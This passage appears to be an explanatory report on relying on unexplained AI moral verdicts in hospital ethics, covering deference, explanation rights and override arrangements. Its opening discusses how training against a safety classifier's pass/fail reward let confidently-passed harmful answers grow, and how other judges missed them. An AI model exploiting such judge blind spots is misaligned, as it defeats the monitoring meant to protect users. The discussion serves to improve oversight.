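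In two further runs, Lee and colleagues used a pass or fail at 50% as the reward instead of Jev's probability, and the harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became more common. One possible reason is that a pass-or-fail reward gives a doubtful answer that passes the same score as a clearly safe one, so training doesn't push the model from the first toward the second.

A second automated judge would have caught few of these errors. Two other safety classifiers confidently passed about half of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had passed. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the overlap would have been about three. After training, human reviewers found ten harmful answers among those Jev had confidently passed. Even the most advanced language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges recognized at most one of the ten. Reviewing only Jev's uncertain verdicts would have missed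 all ten, so Lee and colleagues recommend that people also check a sample of the answers Jev confidently passes.

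## Who may act on an unexplained moral verdict, and when to override it

Suppose the hospital's model has passed every test the hospital could devise. The surgeons enter the file of the woman with gangrene and get "wrong to operate, 80%", which, according to the tests, means that about 80% of ethics consultants would object. The surgeons could call off the operation because of that figure. If the model had returned 10%, they could have used it to justify amputating while she was still refusing. Both uses rely on the same kind of evidence, but the second is much harder to defend.

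### Reliability without an explanation

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not fully explain. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear how lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. A hospital that insists on explanations may therefore reject an accurate model in favor of a less accurate one with a convincing explanation.

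Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this attitude with computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it usually gives trustworthy results, whether or not anyone can follow the process. They add that software for explaining an opaque model may be just as opaque as the model. They list four kinds of evidence that a program, such as one that calculates chemotherapy doses, is reliable. Ethics can supply only some of this evidence.

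| Evidence of reliability | Chemotherapy doses | Moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against known answers or data | Established doses and patients' results | Experts' verdicts only |
| Robustness | Results do not depend on arbitrary features of the program | The same, where people agree on what is arbitrary |
| Record of use | Recoveries and side effects | Complaints and regrets, which do not settle who was right |
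| Expert assessment | Oncologists | Ethicists, perhaps the ones who supplied the labels |

This evidence can justify believing that most consultants would object to the amputation, but not that amputating is wrong.

Durán and Jongsma also deny that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma want the program to supply the facts, and doctors and patients to settle such trade-offs between values by discussion, which leaves no obvious place for a model that weighs values itself.

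Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that once AI systems are more accurate than doctors, doctors will have at least a provisional duty to align their medical verdicts with the AI's. No such duty follows in ethics until someone can show that the model is more accurate than the human expert. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) argue in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, that even medical recommendations can contain hidden value judgments. A program that recommends chemotherapy may have assumed how much pain an extra year of life is worth, and the patient has no way to find out.

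### Whether people hold machines to a double standard

People are often opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that a loan officer may be swayed within seconds by how well-groomed an applicant is, and that people readily invent reasons afterwards. They think critics demand more transparency from machines than human judges have ever provided. Some people's failure to explain their own verdicts about runaway boxcars supports this view.

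Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that the important difference between people and AI systems is how their hidden processes may behave. Human thinking is opaque in much the same way in everyone, and it changes slowly, so people know roughly what to expect from it. AI systems learn from different data for different purposes and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations. The tests of decision models give Hill some support, since they look for failures that a hospital would hardly think to check for in a human consultant, such as a cheerful tone reversing a verdict.

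Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests comparing opaque AI with specialists instead of ordinary people. Someone who leaves home because of a hurricane warning can't follow the meteorologist's reasoning, but leaving is sensible and responsible. The comparison is fair for the person fleeing. However, other meteorologists can check the reasoning behind the warning, and nobody can check the reasoning of a model that returns only a percentage.

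The hospital can fault a bare verdict without appealing to Hill's higher standard, because the verdict also falls short of the ordinary human one. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to justify decisions as people do, in terms of beliefs and goals instead of internal machinery. A hospital would not keep a consultant who wrote "wrong to operate, 80%" and declined to elaborate. A reason might not be what actually moved her, but giving it would commit her to something. If she said that the refusal counts because the patient understands it, a colleague could ask whether the patient understood it yesterday, and could hold her to the same reason in the next case.

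### Taking moral advice on trust

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines a phone app that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. Following the map to a restaurant is reasonable, but following the moral app seems odd even if it is reliable. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) reviews possible explanations. There may be no moral knowledge, or one person may be unable to pass it to another just by stating it. Relying on others may damage a person's character, or people may have a duty to seek *moral understanding*, a grasp of why an act is right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* discusses Hills's earlier distinction between having access to a moral compass and being one.

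A hospital case shows what understanding adds. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a 17-year-old, HIV-positive since birth, who began to refuse his antiretroviral drugs. He clearly understood his situation. His refusal distressed his nurses, but so did the thought of forcing the drugs on him. The ethicist they called agreed that forcing treatment on a distressed patient is sometimes right, especially if a single dose will save his life. But this patient would have to be forced to take the drugs twice a day indefinitely, and they would help him in the long run only if he cooperated.

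A model that returned "respect the refusal" would have led the nurses to the same decision, but they could not have explained it to his family or known what might change it. They would know from the ethicist's reasoning to reconsider if a single injection that lasted a year became available.

This is a serious drawback, but not always a decisive one. If the surgeons defer, they miss a chance to understand, but if they decide wrongly, the patient may lose her foot against her will or die when she could have been saved. Enoch (2014) defends deference for this kind of reason in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, arguing that a person who insists on their own judgment when someone else is more likely to be right is taking risks with other people's interests. A patient with hours to live would probably care more about whether the surgeons got it right than about their moral development.

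The objection is stronger against relying on a model year after year. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) warn in *Artificial Moral Advisors* of moral deskilling, in which people who hand over their moral decisions lose practice at making them. This loss would directly affect a hospital, which needs skilled consultants to judge new cases and notice when the model goes wrong.

In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu describe an AI that takes account of each user's own principles, and they argue that it would strengthen the user's autonomy. That may work for someone deciding how much to give to charity. But in the amputation case the user is the surgeon, and an adviser that followed the surgeon's principles would do nothing for the patient's autonomy.

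### How to recognize a moral expert

Enoch's defense applies only if the surgeons can tell who is more likely to be right, and the philosophers Michael Cholbi and Sarah McGrath have asked how anyone could. People can't check moral advice against later events, as they can a weather forecast. They have to judge the advice themselves, and anyone who can do that reliably has little need of an adviser.

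Moral realists in particular have to explain why many people are suspicious of deferring to moral experts. McGrath, quoted in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argues that if there are deep moral facts that are hard to see, some people should be better than others at finding them. Deferring to those people should then seem as natural as deferring to any other expert. One explanation for the suspicion is that moral experts exist but have no track record that outsiders can check.

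A hospital choosing a consultant can reject candidates who don't know the law, contradict themselves, or profit from the operations they approve. It can also listen to their arguments, since people can often recognize a good argument they would not have thought of. It can't do this with a model that gives no reasons. If it uses such a model, the hospital also has to choose experts twice, first to supply the labels and then to decide whether the model's departures from those labels are mistakes.

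The hospital can still use the model as an opinion poll. If the model predicted that 80% of the profession would object to an operation, the surgeons would have good reason to stop and find out why before going ahead. The hospital must decide separately how much weight the profession's opinion deserves, as it did when it hired its first consultant, presumably for her explanations as well as her verdicts.

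### Reasons that a patient can contest

If the surgeons amputate against the woman's will, she can ask why her refusal did not count. If they say she did not understand the decision, she can challenge that, for instance by asking for another assessment on a day when her mind is clear. But if they say only that 10% of consultants would object, they give her no reasoning to dispute. A defendant who wants to appeal a prison sentence given without reasons has the same problem.

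This argument is strongest when a decision overrides someone's will. If a figure of 80% persuades the surgeons to hold off, they can still say that the patient refused, which is a reason that does not depend on the model. Her daughter may dispute this, and the surgeons can answer her. An unexplained verdict can therefore justify a delay much more easily than it can justify force, though a delay also needs a better reason if it will kill the patient.

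The hospital could ask a language model to write the missing explanation, but Byrnes and Robinson object that it would not give the actual reasons. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a cesarean section because he wants to play golf, then searches the web for reasons doctors commonly give. Those reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended it. A surgeon can test her own explanation by asking whether she would have decided differently if the verdict had been the opposite. If so, the verdict was one of the reasons she acted on, and the patient should hear about it.

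According to Zerilli and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts certain fully automated decisions and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding part of the text.

The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, so having a person sign off at the end does not always avoid the rules. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough.

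The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain listed high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The list includes emergency triage but does not name advice on clinical ethics. Under the act as adopted, this right applies from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the act's rules on high-risk systems. A hospital would therefore need to check which duties are in force.

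These rights could tell the woman how the model used her file, for example that the figure would have been much lower if the file had said she lacked the capacity to decide, but they would not give her a moral justification. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, proposes that public agencies using AI keep the existing human standard of explanation. The agency would remain fully responsible for the decision and have to answer questions about it in ordinary language. A hospital that adopted this rule could use the model's verdict as one piece of evidence, but its surgeons would need their own reasons before operating on someone who refuses.

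### The broken leg

Even a good formula can miss a decisive fact. Meehl's example was a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the movies on a certain night. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare to appear in its data, but anyone can see that he will probably stay home.

The example justifies an override only when a fact is well established, is missing from the formula, and has an obvious effect. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in their 1989 *Science* article that clinicians who are free to override tend to find too many exceptions, so their overrides introduce more errors than they correct.

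Suppose a reviewer notices and overrides 60% of a model's wrong verdicts, but also overrides 10% of its right ones. When verdicts are yes-or-no, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one.

| Per 1,000 verdicts | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes repaired | 180 of 300 | 60 of 100 |
| Mistakes created | 70 of 700 | 90 of 900 |
| Accuracy after review | 81% | 87% |

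With the same skill, the reviewer improves the weaker model by 11 points but makes the better one 3 points worse. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden verdicts were wrong, which gets harder as the model improves.

### What happens when people have the last word

The largest reviews of people working with AI fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The reviewers measured performance differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

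| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed experiments and found that, on average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at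 deciding when to trust the AI.

People can err by accepting the AI's suggestion without looking further, or by ignoring it because they dislike automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the scan.

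The overall loss did not appear in every group of studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no clear effect among studies from 2022–23. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options (−0.27), and a moral verdict is also a choice of this kind. When people created something, such as text or an image, the estimate was positive (+0.19) but could have been due to chance.

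A newer review covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code the experiments, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

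Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI explained its output, whereas the 2024 review had found no clear effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Why nobody can score most moral overrides

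These experiments had correct answers, so the researchers could count how many overrides helped. They could also tell whether the person or the AI was better alone, which made the difference between a gain of 0.46 and a loss of 0.54. A hospital can't tell whether its consultants or the model would be better alone, because nobody knows how often either is right about what is permissible.

Some overrides do rest on facts that the hospital can check:

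| Why the consultant overrides | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The file is wrong | Someone entered "full capacity" instead of "fluctuating" | Correct the entry and run the model again |
| The file lacks a fact | An infection has made the patient delirious, and antibiotics should clear her mind in two days | Confirm the diagnosis and reassess her afterwards |
| The consultant weighs the facts differently | She thinks the profession takes refusals too lightly | None that both sides would accept |

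The delirious patient is the case closest to Meehl's professor, because nearly everyone would agree to wait two days and ask her again if her foot can safely wait. Many other facts that files leave out have disputed implications. For example, a consultant may notice that the patient is frightened of her daughter, and colleagues who accept this may still disagree about what follows from it.

The hospital could ask a panel of other consultants to judge each override, but if the panel shared a bias with the model, it would count an override that corrected that bias as a mistake. A poor score would therefore show only that a consultant judges differently from other consultants.

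The hospital can still measure whether overrides are consistent by giving the same files and model verdicts to several consultants, or to one consultant months apart. If they override different files each time, the overrides are putting back the noise that the model removed. If several consultants independently override the same kind of verdict, they have probably noticed a problem with it, though they may just share a prejudice.

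### Arrangements for review

Byrnes and Robinson think hospitals face a dilemma about how much authority to give a model. If clinicians may ignore its advice, they will follow it when they already agree and ignore it when they don't, so there is little point in consulting it. If they must follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation, even one caused by a typing error. Clinicians don't have to obey human ethicists either, but ethicists give reasons that a clinician has to answer, and they can learn facts in conversation that aren't covered by any form.

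A middle option is to let the model's verdict determine the next step but not the treatment. For example, the hospital could require a second assessment of the patient whenever the model and the consultant disagree, and still leave the decision to people. The main ways of doing this catch different errors.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives a second opinion after the consultant has decided | The consultant's lapses | Errors that the two share |
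| Another person reviews disagreements | Lapses and some of the model's errors | Errors on which the two agree |
| People decide uncertain or unusual cases | Gaps in the training data | Confident errors in cases that look familiar |
| Staff record every override and its reason | Repeated conflict over one kind of case | Bad verdicts that nobody questions |
| Fresh experts judge a sample of files again | Changes in facts, law or moral opinion | Bias that the new experts share |

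If the consultant writes down her verdict and her reason before she sees the model's verdict, she can learn something from a disagreement. Otherwise, she may agree with the model only because she deferred to it. Véliz and colleagues call the tendency to trust such systems too much *automation complacency*.

Suppose she departs from her own settled view on 8% of files, as in the earlier example, and the model departs from it on 10%, independently of her errors. Over 1,000 files, her verdicts and the model's will differ on about 164, including 72 of her 80 errors. If she reconsiders those 164 files and errs on 8% of them, about 21 of her final verdicts will depart from her settled view, instead of 80. The real gain would be smaller, because both kinds of error are more likely on hard cases and because she may defer to the model. Still, this arrangement uses the model to remove noise, which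 is what it does best, and leaves the weighing of reasons to her.

It also weakens an objection about cost. Byrnes and Robinson argue that hospitals want such models to save money on ethicists, so hiring ethicists to check the model cancels the saving. That would be true if the ethicists rechecked all 1,000 cases, but an outside reviewer who saw the 164 disagreements and a random 50 of the other files would read only 214. The random sample is necessary because the consultant and the model will sometimes agree on a wrong verdict. But small hospitals with no consultant could not use this arrangement, and they are the most likely to want the model.

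Referral should depend on the type of case as well as the model's probability. A person should review any case the model rates near 50%. The hospital could also list combinations of circumstances that were rare in the training data, such as a competent refusal of a life-saving operation, and send those cases to a consultant regardless of the model's output.

A record of overrides is useful only if following the model takes as much effort to document as overriding it. If only overrides require a written reason, busy staff will follow the model. The hospital could ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases. If 30 of the year's 40 overrides then involve competent patients refusing treatment, either the model or the staff are making a systematic mistake about such refusals, and the hospital should consult people outside it.

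Models also go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that learns to predict serious cancers in a district with a toxic factory and still predicts them years after the factory has closed. Liu, Moore and colleagues note that people's values also shift with experience and events, sometimes quickly, so an adviser that isn't updated may apply values its users no longer hold. The hospital should therefore have experts judge a sample of recent files every year or two, without seeing the model's verdicts or any earlier ones.

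These experts should not be people who have worked with the model for years. Their judgments may have moved toward its verdicts, in which case refitting the model to them would partly train it on its own output. Consultants from another hospital would avoid this problem, but they could still share the profession's bias. To check for that bias, the hospital could give the same files to people who see the decisions from another side, such as palliative care nurses, disability advocates and former patients who refused an operation. If they judge refusals very differently from the consultants, the hospital will have to decide whose verdicts the model should learn and justify its choice.
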